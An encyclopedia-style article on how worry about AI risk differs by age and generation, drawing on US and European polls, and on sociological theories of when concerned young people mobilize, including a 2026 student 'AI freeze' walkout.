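# Generational differences in perceiving AI risk and the conditions for youth mobilization

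## What generations, AI risk and youth movements are

People of different ages judge the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) differently. Researchers study how far worry about AI depends on a person's age or on when they grew up, and under what conditions worried young people organize and protest. Polling organizations have gathered most of the evidence on age and worry, mainly in the United States. The theory of protest comes from sociology and social psychology, and scholars developed much of it by studying older causes such as nuclear weapons and civil rights.

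In the United States, worry about AI is much more common among young adults than protest against it. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) reported for the Pew Research Center that in June 2026, 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. On 20 October 2026, students walked out in a nationwide protest for an "AI freeze", which drew dozens of people at the State University of New York at Purchase, according to News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026).

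### Age groups, birth cohorts and generations

An age group is the people in a given age range at the time of a survey, such as adults aged 18 to 29. A birth cohort is the people born in the same span of years, whom researchers can follow as they grow older. The generations that pollsters name are long birth cohorts. Gallup and Pew, for example, define Generation Z as everyone born from 1997 to 2012. Its members turn 14 to 29 in 2026, so it includes nearly every adult under 30, but its youngest members are too young for surveys of adults.

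The difference matters when comparing surveys from different years. The adults under 30 whom Pew polled in 2021 were born between about 1991 and 2003, and those it polled in 2026 between about 1996 and 2008. By 2026, people who were 25 to 29 in 2021 had left the group, and those who were 13 to 17 had entered it. A change in the answers of under-30s may therefore mean that people changed their minds or that the group's membership changed.

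An age effect is a difference that comes from people's stage of life. For example, in any decade, someone looking for a first job may fear automation more than someone with a pension. A period effect comes from events that reach everyone at once, such as the launch of a new technology. A cohort effect comes from the years in which people were born and grew up, and it stays with them as they age. A single survey cannot separate age effects from cohort effects, because everyone who is 20 in 2026 was born in about 2006. Repeated surveys only partly solve this problem. Age always equals the survey year minus the birth year, so analysts need an assumption from outside the data to estimate how much each effect contributes.

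In *The Problem of Generations*, the sociologist Karl Mannheim (1928) argued that a shared span of birth years is not enough to make a generation. He compared belonging to a generation with belonging to a social class. Workers hold a class position whether or not they know it, and people likewise cannot change their year of birth. Contemporaries share a "location" in history, meaning that they can meet the same events at the same point in their lives. The timing matters because, in his account, early impressions form a natural view of the world, and people interpret later experience through that view even if they spend their lives rejecting it. Older people live through the same events with earlier experience already behind them. Mannheim thought that people begin to question the world for themselves at about 17.

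A common location, though, only gives young people the potential to form what Mannheim called an actual generation, meaning people of similar age who take part in the same social and intellectual currents. He denied that young people in Prussia and China around 1800 shared even a location, since they had no history in common. Young Prussian peasants and townspeople did share one, but the upheavals that affected the towns hardly touched remote villages. The peasants' sons joined the actual generation when the wars against Napoleon stirred up every class.

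People who take part in the same currents can still disagree about them. Among young Germans after 1800, one camp became romantic and conservative and another rationalist and liberal, both in response to the same events. Mannheim called such camps "generation units". In a footnote, he called it false to assume that the young are progressive and the old conservative, and gave the example of German student associations that were less progressive than the old liberals of his day. He also wrote that the groups of the German Youth Movement were mostly cliques, held together more by a feeling of belonging to one generation than by any definite objective.

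The sociologists Aboim and Vasconcelos object that the generation unit depends on deliberate self-awareness and is too narrow to explain wider generational change. Their objection is partly right for AI, because people can change how they study or make friends well before they think of themselves as a group. Mannheim's stricter terms are still a useful check on the label "Generation Z". When OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the oldest members of Generation Z were 25 and the youngest were 10, so they are unlikely to have first encountered it in the same way. They also disagree about AI. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 11% of adults under 30 were more excited than concerned about it, and roughly a third were equally excited and concerned.

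### Kinds of AI risk

AI risk, in the broadest sense, is any harm that AI may cause, from a lost job to human extinction. Some of these harms already have identifiable victims, including graduates whose entry-level jobs companies have automated, pupils who no longer learn to write because chatbots do it for them, teenagers whose classmates make fake sexual images of them, and lonely users whose conversations with chatbots lead to delusion or self-harm.

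Other harms, such as damage to democracy, the environment or people's ability to connect with each other, fall on society as a whole and are harder for any one person to point to. Survey respondents distinguish between AI's effects on society and its effects on themselves. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 40% of US adults told Pew that AI would be negative for society, while 31% said it would be negative for them personally.

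Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Nobody has experienced such an event, so anyone who believes in the danger must rely on an argument or an expert's warning.

In practice, people mix these kinds together. NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026) listed jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety among the concerns that speakers would raise at the October protest. Job risks are especially hard to classify. A senior who cannot find a programming job is already harmed, whereas Pew asks Americans to make a forecast about society: whether AI will lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years. If many respondents predict fewer jobs, that is weak evidence that they feel threatened themselves.

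### Belief, worry and what people do about them

Reports on public opinion often use "concern" to mean several things. Risk perception is a belief about how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Worry is a feeling, and it may not match the belief. In Pew's June 2026 survey, Americans aged 65 and over were the least likely to expect AI to reduce jobs (63%, against 72% to 74% in the younger age groups), yet they were the most likely to be more concerned than excited about it (59%). Perhaps many of them worry about something other than work.

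Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues. A student can be worried about AI and still decide how to vote, or how to spend a Saturday, based only on rent. Pew's question on concern and excitement cannot measure salience, since mild unease and dread both count as "more concerned than excited" if the person feels even less excitement. Equally worried people can also have different policy preferences. One may want a ban on chatbots for children while another wants a halt to the training of new models or no new law at all. Action is what people do, from signing a petition to joining a march.

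Some kinds of concern lead to action more than others. *The social psychology of protest* (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013) describes a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, on people who get less than they think they deserve. Feeling dissatisfied or indignant about the shortfall had more influence on whether they took action than noticing it did. Worry is different from indignation, so campaigners may learn little about indignation from a poll that measures worry.

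### From sympathy to participation

The classic account of how sympathizers become protesters, or fail to, comes from a 1987 study by the Dutch researchers Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema. They surveyed people about a large demonstration against the deployment of cruise missiles in the Netherlands. The textbook chapter *Micromobilization* reports that 74% of the sample opposed the missiles and 4% took part in the demonstration. If all the demonstrators opposed the missiles, about one opponent in 18 took part.

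Klandermans and Oegema explained the loss by dividing participation into four steps. A person must first belong to the movement's "mobilization potential", the people it could win over because they view its aims and methods favourably. That person must then hear about the event, want to go, and overcome any obstacles on the day, such as illness or work. People drop out at each step, and each step requires different work from organizers. Klandermans calls persuading people that a cause is right "consensus mobilization" and getting them to take part "action mobilization". The Dutch peace movement had done very well at consensus mobilization.

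Walgrave and Klandermans (2010) note that none of the people whom the organizers failed to target took part in the event, though this finding needs some caution because only 4% of the sample went at all. Motivation depended partly on whether people thought that going would achieve something. It was enough to believe that a march would push the Dutch government to work against the nuclear arms race, even if it would not stop the missiles. Knowing others who planned to go also helped. Friends, relatives and neighbours had more influence on who intended to take part than contact with a peace organization did.

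A later study by the same two researchers, on a petition against the missiles, measured how many people dropped out after deciding to take part. Of those who said they would sign, 18.2% had changed their minds several months later, and 14.8% of the rest still did not sign. About 70 of every 100 people who meant to sign therefore did so. Dropout was highest among people with weak commitment, little support around them, or no contact with other signers. Signing a petition takes almost no effort, so these figures probably understate the dropout when people are asked to give up a day.

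People who agree with a movement's goals can stay inactive even after a disaster close to home. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, residents formed an organization to stop the plant from restarting. Only 13% of the residents who agreed with its goals took part in its activities. Among the others, 26% had not heard of the organization and 8% said that nobody had invited them, so about a third had not been reached. Family, personal or economic pressures kept another quarter away. Just 4% denied that the problem was serious. These are the reasons people gave to interviewers, and some may have said they were too busy when they were not interested, but the pattern fits the Dutch one.

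Later research supports the idea of steps but complicates it. *Actual, Potential, and Non-Participants* (Mercea, Santos and Hoffmann, 2025) uses surveys from Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Romania and the United Kingdom to compare people who had protested, people who would consider it and people who would not. Some factors made each further step more likely. Others distinguished the first two groups from the third, but not from each other. A factor that makes people open to protest may therefore not make them any more likely to take part.

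The 55% of young American adults who are more concerned than excited about AI are not the mobilization potential of a campaign to freeze it. Dutch respondents who opposed the missiles agreed with the marchers' demand, whereas Pew's respondents said only how they felt about AI, and many of them may dislike a freeze or walkouts. Low turnout is also normal. Klandermans (2015) writes in *Collective Action* that even mass mobilization rarely involves more than a few percent of a population. In surveys of 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, a steady 6% to 7% of people had joined a lawful demonstration in the past year, so 4% at a single event was a high turnout.

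Students are freer than most adults to join a movement because fewer of them have jobs, spouses or children. Sociologists call this biographical availability. Among the volunteers of Freedom Summer, the 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi, 22% had full-time jobs, fewer than 10% were married and 2% were parents. However, availability only helps with the last step of mobilization, which is taking part.

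### The conditions for mobilization

Researchers who study protest list several conditions for it, beginning with a grievance, which is a harm that people consider unjust and blame on someone. A worried person may not have a grievance yet, since people also worry about floods and illnesses, which are often nobody's fault.

Campaigners try to supply the missing blame with a frame, an account of what is wrong, who is responsible, what should happen instead and why people should act. Irreplaceable, the group behind the October walkout, gave a short example in *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, arguing that the heads of big technology companies are determining the future of AI and that the people should determine it instead.

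Collective identity is a person's sense of belonging to a group that shares a condition and a cause. Most such identities are dormant until something makes them matter. In Klandermans's example, a plan to build a waste incinerator next to a neighbourhood can quickly make residents think of themselves as neighbours. It is uncertain whether AI can create a similar sense of belonging among young people, given how much their feelings about it differ.

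Efficacy is the belief that people can bring about the change they want by acting together. It depends partly on what people expect of each other, because someone who expects few others to turn up has good reason to stay home, which makes a low turnout more likely.

Mobilization also requires someone to ask people to take part. A mobilizing structure consists of the organizations, networks and routines through which people receive that request. Organizers can use existing structures, such as churches, unions and student groups, or build their own, which takes more effort but gives them a network they can rely on.

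Political opportunity means political conditions that make protest more likely to succeed, such as divided elites or an approaching election. Scholars turned to opportunities and resources in the 1970s and 1980s because, as van Stekelenburg and Klandermans put it, "grievances abound while protest does not".

A youth movement is sustained collective action in which young people are most of the participants and many of the leaders. A one-day walkout alone does not qualify, even if every campus in the country joins. A long campaign does not qualify either if older activists make the decisions and students only take part.

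## How worry about AI differs by age and how the gap has changed

In 2021, adults under 30 were the least worried age group in the United States. By 2026 they were about as worried as people over 65. The clearest evidence of this change is a question that the Pew Research Center has put to American adults six times. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. These are the shares who were more concerned than excited, from McClain and Park:

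| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | 37% |
| December 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 52% |
| August 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 50% |
| June 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 52% |

The surveys are unevenly spaced. Pew ran the December 2022 survey about two weeks after ChatGPT's release and the next one less than eight months later. Between those two surveys, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. For people over 30, that was nearly all of the increase since 2021.

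After 2023, concern rose by another 13 points among under-30s, barely changed among people in their 30s and 40s and people over 65, and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups grew from 12 points in 2021 to 20 in 2024, then shrank to 4 in 2026. McClain and Park stress the rise among the young, but the fall among people aged 50 to 64 also explains much of the change in how the groups rank. That group used to be nearly as worried as people over 65 and is now the least worried.

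The share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned also fell, from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026. That 14-point fall equals more than half of the 24-point rise in concern, and the rest of the rise came from people who had been in the middle.

The question has changed little. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", and in later surveys it asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)" (Pew Research Center, *Topline*, 2025). The new wording probably made little difference, since the national figure moved by only one point between 2021 and 2022. Pew ran the surveys entirely online until June 2024 and has since interviewed a few people by telephone.

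### How precise the figures for young adults are

Pew's samples have shrunk from 10,260 adults in 2021 (NPR, *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars*, 2022) to 5,023 in 2025 and 3,488 in 2026. Only 569 of the 2026 respondents were under 30. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), which draws on the same survey, gives its margins of error as 1.8 percentage points for all adults, 4.7 for under-30s and 3.9 for people over 65. The true figure for young adults is therefore probably between 50% and 60%, and the majority that made headlines in August 2026 may be very thin.

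Comparisons between groups are even less certain, because both figures have sampling error. The margin of error for a difference is roughly the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. For the youngest and oldest groups in 2026, that is √(4.7² + 3.9²), or about 6 points, so the 4-point gap between them could easily be chance. The 8-point gap between under-30s and people aged 50 to 64 exceeds its margin of about 5.9 points, and the 8-point rise among under-30s between 2025 and 2026 narrowly exceeds its margin of 6.3. The 3-point dip in 2024 is too small to mean much, but the 24-point rise since 2021 is far larger than sampling error could explain.

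Pew cannot easily get more precise figures for adults under 30 by polling more people. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a May 2026 survey for which Pew invited every active member of its panel, and 9,750 answered. Only 835 of them were under 30, and the margin of error for that group was 4.2 percentage points. Pew's 2025 survey on AI had about half as many respondents in total, but 761 of them were under 30, and the margin of error for that group was the same.

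These margins of error cover only random sampling error. Pew recruits its panel by post, and after refusals and dropouts the cumulative response rate is about 3%. Weighting corrects for differences in age, education, party and many other characteristics, but young people who agree to fill in surveys may still feel differently about technology from those who don't respond, and weighting cannot correct for that.

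### Gallup's question about harm and good

Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 answering "more harm" was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The 11-point rise from 2025 to 2026 was the largest in any age group.

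In both the Pew and Gallup series, worry among young people dipped slightly in 2024 and then rose steeply, by 16 points in Pew's data and 20 in Gallup's over two years. The two organizations asked different questions of different samples, so a fluke in one panel is unlikely to explain the pattern.

Gallup and Pew show different trends among adults as a whole. In Gallup's data, the share who see more harm than good in AI fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, while Pew's figure for concern stayed between 50% and 52%. The two also differ on how young adults compare with older ones. In Gallup's data, under-30s were 10 points below the national figure in 2023 and 8 points above it in 2026. If they make up about a fifth of adults, the share of older adults who see more harm than good fell from roughly 42% to 37% over those three years. In Pew's data, under-30s have caught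 up with older adults but not passed them.

Wording could account for much of this. Gallup asks whether AI does more harm or good, while Pew asks how people feel about its spread. Someone who thinks the harm and good balance out may still feel uneasy about AI spreading further, and would then give the middle answer to Gallup but not to Pew. In 2026, 52% of Americans gave the middle answer to Gallup and 37% to Pew.

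Another Pew question supports this explanation. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop, et al., 2026) reports a February 2026 survey that asked 5,119 adults whether AI's effect on society over the next 20 years would be positive or negative. This question also called for a verdict, and the young were again the most negative, with 48% of under-30s expecting a negative effect, against 35% of people over 65. Part of the gap arises because 21% of the oldest group said they were not sure, compared with 8% of the youngest. Leaving out those who were unsure, the figures are 52% and 44%, which narrows the gap from 13 points to 8. In the same survey, age made almost no difference to whether people thought AI was advancing too quickly, with 61% to 65% of every group agreeing.

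An older person who knows little about AI can be concerned about it without being ready to call it harmful. That would explain why people over 65 score highest on Pew's question about feelings and lowest on its question about society. A claim such as "the young are now the most worried about AI" can therefore be right or wrong depending on which question it refers to.

### Did people change their minds, or did new people arrive?

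Little of the rise in concern about AI among under-30s comes from younger people replacing those who turned 30. People aged 18 to 29 in 2021 were 23 to 34 in 2026. Those still under 30 were in Pew's youngest age group, where 55% were more concerned than excited, and the rest were in the next group, where 51% were. If they were typical of their age groups, about 53% of this birth cohort was more concerned than excited in 2026, up from 31% in 2021. That rise of about 22 points is almost as large as the 24-point rise among under-30s.

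Replacement alone, with younger people entering the group as older ones leave, is unlikely to explain the rise in concern between 2021 and 2026. Seven of the twelve birth years in the 2026 group were already in it in 2021, and the other five, aged 18 to 22 in 2026, had joined since. If the share who were more concerned than excited had stayed at 31% among the first seven, it would have had to be nearly 89% among the newcomers to bring the group to 55%. That is far higher than any age group's figure in any year. Replacement can explain even less of the 13-point jump between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, because only about a twentieth of the group can have turned over in that time.

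So most of the change came from people changing their minds. It is harder to tell why they did, because birth year equals calendar year minus age, which ties age, period and cohort effects together. Suppose worry changes by *a* points with each year of ageing, *p* points with each calendar year, and *c* points with each later year of birth. Following one cohort for a year gives *a* + *p*. Comparing people one year apart in age in a single survey gives *a* − *c*. Comparing 25-year-olds in one year with 25-year-olds the next gives *p* + *c*, but that is the first quantity minus the second, so it adds no information. With three unknowns and only two independent equations, an analyst can add any number to *a* and *c*, subtract it from *p*, and fit the data exactly as well.

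For example, if worry rises by 5 points a year in every cohort and people of all ages are equally worried in each survey, events could explain the whole rise (*p* = 5, *a* = *c* = 0). But the same figures would appear if events had no effect, ageing added 5 points a year, and people born in each year were 5 points more worried than those born the year before had been at the same age. This second account is absurd because it implies that people born in 2006 are 200 points more worried than people born in 1966 were at their age, on a 100-point scale. A mixture with 4 points for events and 1 each for ageing and birth year would imply a difference of 40 points, which is possible. Common sense therefore rules out the extreme answers but leaves a range of moderate ones.

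This problem affects only steady trends. People age at a constant rate, so when concern rises sharply in every age group within eight months, as it did in 2023, the cause must be an event. The obvious candidate is the arrival of ChatGPT and the publicity that followed.

The slower rise among under-30s after 2023 is harder to explain. It cannot be a fixed effect of being young, because people of the same age were much less worried in 2021. It could come from weak hiring, which most affects people at the stage of life when many are looking for a first job. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) puts unemployment among college graduates under 29 at 3.7% since 2022, up from 3.1% before the pandemic. Axios adds that research finds far fewer job losses from AI than people believe, and that remote work may be partly to blame for the slow hiring. Young people may then be reacting more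 to the job market, or to headlines about it, than to AI's effects on them.

Alternatively, today's young adults may be forming a lasting view of AI, as Mannheim's account of early impressions would suggest. Both explanations fit the figures up to 2026, but they lead to different predictions. If the cause is the search for a first job, concern should ease among today's 25-year-olds as they settle into careers and appear in the next group of first-time job seekers. If it is a cohort effect, today's 25-year-olds will still be unusually worried at 45. Pew draws its samples from a standing panel, so some members have probably answered the question more than once. Following them would show who changed and when, but it would still take years to tell the two explanations apart.

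### Whether older people are more apprehensive

Before 2025, researchers usually found that older people worried more about AI, and that was still true in much of the world in 2025. In *Concern and excitement about AI*, a summary of a Pew study of 25 countries, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report that older adults were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited, as were women, people with less education and people who used the internet less. Across the countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, against about half in the United States, so the age gap that recently narrowed in America may not have narrowed elsewhere.

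In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) reanalysed Pew's August 2024 US survey, conducted when the age gap was at its widest. They sorted 5,255 respondents into four groups based on patterns in their answers to nine questions, six of them about specific worries such as job loss and impersonation. About 29% were extremely concerned about nearly everything, 43% were very concerned, and 17.5% were somewhat concerned. The remaining 11% had mixed views but were the most excited about AI and the most willing to trust it.

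They then estimated how age and other traits predicted membership of each group, holding the rest constant. Compared with people aged 30 to 49, those over 65 had about half the odds of being in the least worried group rather than the very concerned one (an odds ratio of 0.49). They also had lower odds of being in the most alarmed group (0.70). Older Americans were more worried on average because so few of them were relaxed about AI. Under-30s did not differ clearly from 30-to-49s on either measure.

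These results predate most of the rise among the young, so they cannot explain it. They suggest caution about treating age as a powerful influence, because age, gender, party, ideology, education, income, race and region together barely improved the prediction of which group a person belonged to (a pseudo-R² of 0.025, where 0 means no improvement).

### What else predicts worry

Concern about AI varies more with how much people use it than with their age. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam et al., 2025) reports that in Pew's June 2025 survey, 42% of people who interacted with AI at least several times a day were more concerned than excited, compared with 62% of those who did so less than several times a week. Younger people use AI more, but age alone cannot explain this gap. Concern in the four age groups that year ranged from 47% to 56%, so if use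 made no difference among people of the same age, both figures would fall within that range.

Worried people may avoid AI, so that does not prove that using it calms people. In June 2026, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 21% of people who were more concerned than excited used chatbots for health questions, compared with 60% of those who were more excited. Recent trends among young adults also count against a simple calming effect. The share of under-30s using chatbots rose from 55% in 2024 to 66% in 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, though the question's wording changed slightly. Concern among under-30s rose by 16 points over roughly the same period.

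How much people have heard about AI predicts their concern less well than age does. In Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), 47% of people who had heard a lot about AI were more concerned than excited, compared with 58% of those who had heard a little. Younger people had heard more about AI, and the age groups differed by up to 19 points that year, so age alone could explain much of this difference. Concern had also risen in both groups since December 2022, by 16 points among those who had heard a lot and 19 points among those who had heard a little.

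The evidence for a difference between men and women is stronger. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 55% of women and 45% of men were more concerned than excited about AI, a slightly larger gap than between the oldest and youngest adults. When Rafe and colleagues held age and the other traits constant, men had about twice the odds of women of being in the least worried group. The evidence on education is less clear. In Pew's data, concern ranged from 43% among people with postgraduate degrees to 54% among those who had not gone beyond high school, but Rafe and colleagues found no distinct effect of education after accounting for the other traits. Both results can be right, because Rafe and colleagues were predicting broad patterns of worry, while Pew's figures come from one question.

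Democrats and Republicans used to differ in how much AI worried them, but on this question they no longer do. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. The Republican share fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%. Concern changed similarly by age, rising among the young and falling among people aged 50 to 64. Young Americans lean more Democratic than their elders, so the narrowing of the age and party gaps may partly be the same change. Testing that would require figures broken down by both age and party, such as the views of young Republicans in each year.

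People who distrust AI companies see more risk in AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. It measured perceived risk by agreement with four statements, which ranged from AI being harmful to the respondent personally to AI causing human extinction. Perceived risk had a correlation of −0.39 with trust in AI companies, −0.43 with trust in AI systems, and only −0.11 with how often people used AI or saw news about it (0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). These correlations do not adjust for age. The regressions that included age predicted support for slowing or banning advanced AI, not perceived risk. Older people were slightly more supportive, but trust and perceived risk had much larger effects.

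Trust among young adults has since fallen sharply. Gallup found that the share of under-30s with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly dropped from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share with no trust rose from 29% to 41%. Over the same year, the share who believe AI does more harm than good had its largest increase. Lost trust may have caused the worry, or the worry may have reduced trust. The two questions may also measure a single attitude, since someone who has come to dislike AI is likely to answer both negatively.

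## Which AI risks each age group fears and what it wants done

Americans under 30 are more worried than older adults about AI replacing jobs they rely on, and more opposed to the military using it. The age groups differ less on most other risks, partly because more older people say they don't know. The limited evidence on human extinction does not suggest that young people fear it more.

### Jobs

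Most Americans of every age expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years. That view has spread fastest among the young, as these figures from McClain and Park show:

| Age | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% |

In 2024, under-30s were less pessimistic about jobs than people aged 30 to 64. By 2026, the two groups were equally pessimistic.

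Results from other polls differ on whether the young are the most pessimistic. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed 1,397 US adults by telephone in March 2026. Among Generation Z adults, 81% expected AI to decrease "the number of job opportunities for people", compared with 71% of millennials (born 1981 to 1996), 67% of Generation X (1965 to 1980), 66% of baby boomers (1946 to 1964) and 57% of the Silent Generation (1928 to 1945). Two months later, CBS News (2026) found that younger Americans were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to take away jobs.

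Wording may explain part of the disagreement, because job opportunities can shrink much faster than the number of jobs. This happens when a company stops hiring graduates but keeps its existing staff, and people looking for their first job are the most likely to notice. Familiarity with AI is unlikely to explain both results. CBS suggests that young people may be less gloomy because they know AI better, but Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor, pointed out that the generation most familiar with AI was the least optimistic about work.

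Young adults stand out more when asked about their own prospects. In a May 2026 YouGov poll of US adults for *The Economist*, 60% of under-30s were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they and their families depended on, compared with 51% of all adults. People with family incomes below $50,000 were also more worried than those with higher incomes (56% against 47%), so some of the age gap may come from young people earning less.

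The *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), run by Harvard's Institute of Politics (IOP), found that 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects in November 2025, more than said the same of outsourcing (48%) or immigration (31%). More expected AI to take opportunities away from them than to create them (44% to 14%), and more thought it would make work less meaningful than more meaningful (41% to 14%). The poll surveys only this age group, so it cannot show that these worries are specific to young adults. According to McClain and Park, Pew has found worry about job losses among teenagers too.

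One result from the Quinnipiac University Poll seems inconsistent with YouGov's 60%. Only 26% of employed Generation Z respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, compared with 34% of millennials, 25% of Generation X and 35% of baby boomers. The order of the generations means little because the groups are small. If a fifth of the 800 employed respondents belonged to Generation Z, the margin of error for them would be nearly 10 points. Even so, 26% is far below 60%.

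The Quinnipiac poll asked workers about their current jobs, while the YouGov poll also asked students and the unemployed, and included jobs that supported the respondent's family. Young people seem to fear mainly for jobs they do not have yet. A student who waits tables may not care whether that job still exists in ten years but may worry a great deal about their later career. Young workers' current jobs also seem to involve less AI. Only 21% of employed members of Generation Z used it at work, compared with 37% of millennials and 39% of Generation X. *Youth poll* (Talev, August 2026) reports that only 3% of Americans aged 18 to 34 said they had lost a job to AI.

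### Harms to daily life, education and security

Under-30s are also the most likely to expect AI to be bad for them personally. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026), which reports the February 2026 survey, 37% of under-30s expected AI to affect their own lives negatively over the next 20 years, compared with 30% of people aged 30 to 49 and 28% in each of the two older groups.

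However, 29% of people over 65 were not sure how AI would affect them, compared with 12% of under-30s. Excluding those who were unsure, 42% of the youngest group and 39% of the oldest expected a negative effect, compared with about 35% of the two middle groups. The same adjustment to Pew's question about society left an 8-point gap between the youngest and oldest, which suggests that young adults differ from the oldest more in how they see the country's future than in how they see their own.

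The March survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll covered more specific harms:

| View of AI | Gen Z | Millennials | Gen X | Boomers | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good in daily life | 55% | 52% | 57% | 58% | 48% |
| More harm than good in education | 68% | 66% | 67% | 60% | 47% |
| More harm than good in health care | 48% | 41% | 50% | 41% | 35% |
| Oppose military use for surveillance | 58% | 49% | 37% | 36% | 29% |

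Views on AI in daily life and health care show no steady trend with age. On education, people of student age are hardly more negative than people of their parents' age. The Silent Generation seems less negative on all three topics, but about 30% of its members gave no opinion on each.

Military use divides the generations much more. Generation Z opposed letting the armed forces use AI to select targets, 69% to 24%, while the Silent Generation supported it, 47% to 32%. Some of this opposition may be to war rather than to AI. The United States was fighting Iran at the time, and Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026), conducted about a week later, found that 55% of 18-to-29-year-olds thought the military action was not in the American people's interest, while 18% thought it was. Asking about the same uses of AI in peacetime, or about surveillance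 without AI, would help separate the two kinds of opposition.

The age pattern reverses for fake videos. In Quinnipiac's survey, 76% of Generation Z felt very or somewhat confident they could tell a real video from one made with AI, compared with 35% of baby boomers and 21% of the Silent Generation. That confidence may be misplaced, since 38% of Generation Z had shared a video they later found out was AI-generated, compared with 18% of baby boomers. This gap might also exist because young people share more videos or because older people are less likely to find out that a video was fake.

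Young adults also worry about harms that are harder to measure. McClain and Park report from Pew's earlier surveys that adults under 30 largely expect AI to make it harder to be creative and to connect with other people. Most of them use chatbots, and they are as likely to say that chatbots hurt their own creativity as to say that chatbots help it.

### Extinction and loss of control

Many Americans worry about catastrophic AI risk. In September 2026, after widely reported warnings about AI agents acting outside human control, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in the same month that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Both results cover adults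 of all ages.

There is much less evidence on how the fear varies with age. The closest thing to a comparison is in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which sets two surveys side by side. Both asked whether people agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed, and in 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did.

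The 30-point gap is too big to be sampling error, but it is poor evidence about young people in general. Students at one highly selective university are unusual in many ways besides their age. The voters answered two months after hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed the same sentence as a public statement, and the publicity may have raised agreement. The question was also about priorities, so a student who thinks extinction is quite possible could still disagree because climate change seems more pressing.

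Kestin and Soares also surveyed the audience at a talk on the subject at Harvard in March 2026. Before the talk, the median listener put the chance that AI would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity at about 50%. But the listeners had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only 4 of the 89 who completed both questionnaires were undergraduates. Among listeners who knew little about the subject, the average estimate rose by 12 points during the evening. They may have felt some pressure to agree with Soares, who gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, but newcomers also may not hold their opinions on this risk firmly. If so, age differences measured in one year may not last.

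Indirect evidence also doesn't suggest that young adults especially fear extinction from AI. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 35% of Generation Z were "very concerned" about AI, compared with between 31% and 39% of each other generation. Young adults would probably stand out on that question if they feared extinction far more than everyone else, although less fear of other harms could hide the difference. In September, 52% of all adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so by themselves. Young people's opposition to military AI fits the first worry better than the second.

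### Evidence from other countries

Young Europeans also fear losing work to AI. A European Commission survey of 18 member states in spring 2026 found this fear highest among younger, poorer and less educated respondents, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026). YouGov's American poll showed the same pattern for age and income. The three traits overlap, since young people usually earn less and some are still studying, so it is unclear how much age itself matters. European students also reported the largest time savings from AI of any group, at nine hours a month, so they can evidently find it both useful and threatening.

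The Next Web's conclusion that Europe presents "the same" picture as the United States is reasonable for jobs but not for worry about AI in general, which was more common among older adults in Pew's 25-country study. Both findings can be true of the same country because retired people may feel uneasy about a technology they seldom use, while young people worry about a narrower threat to their income.

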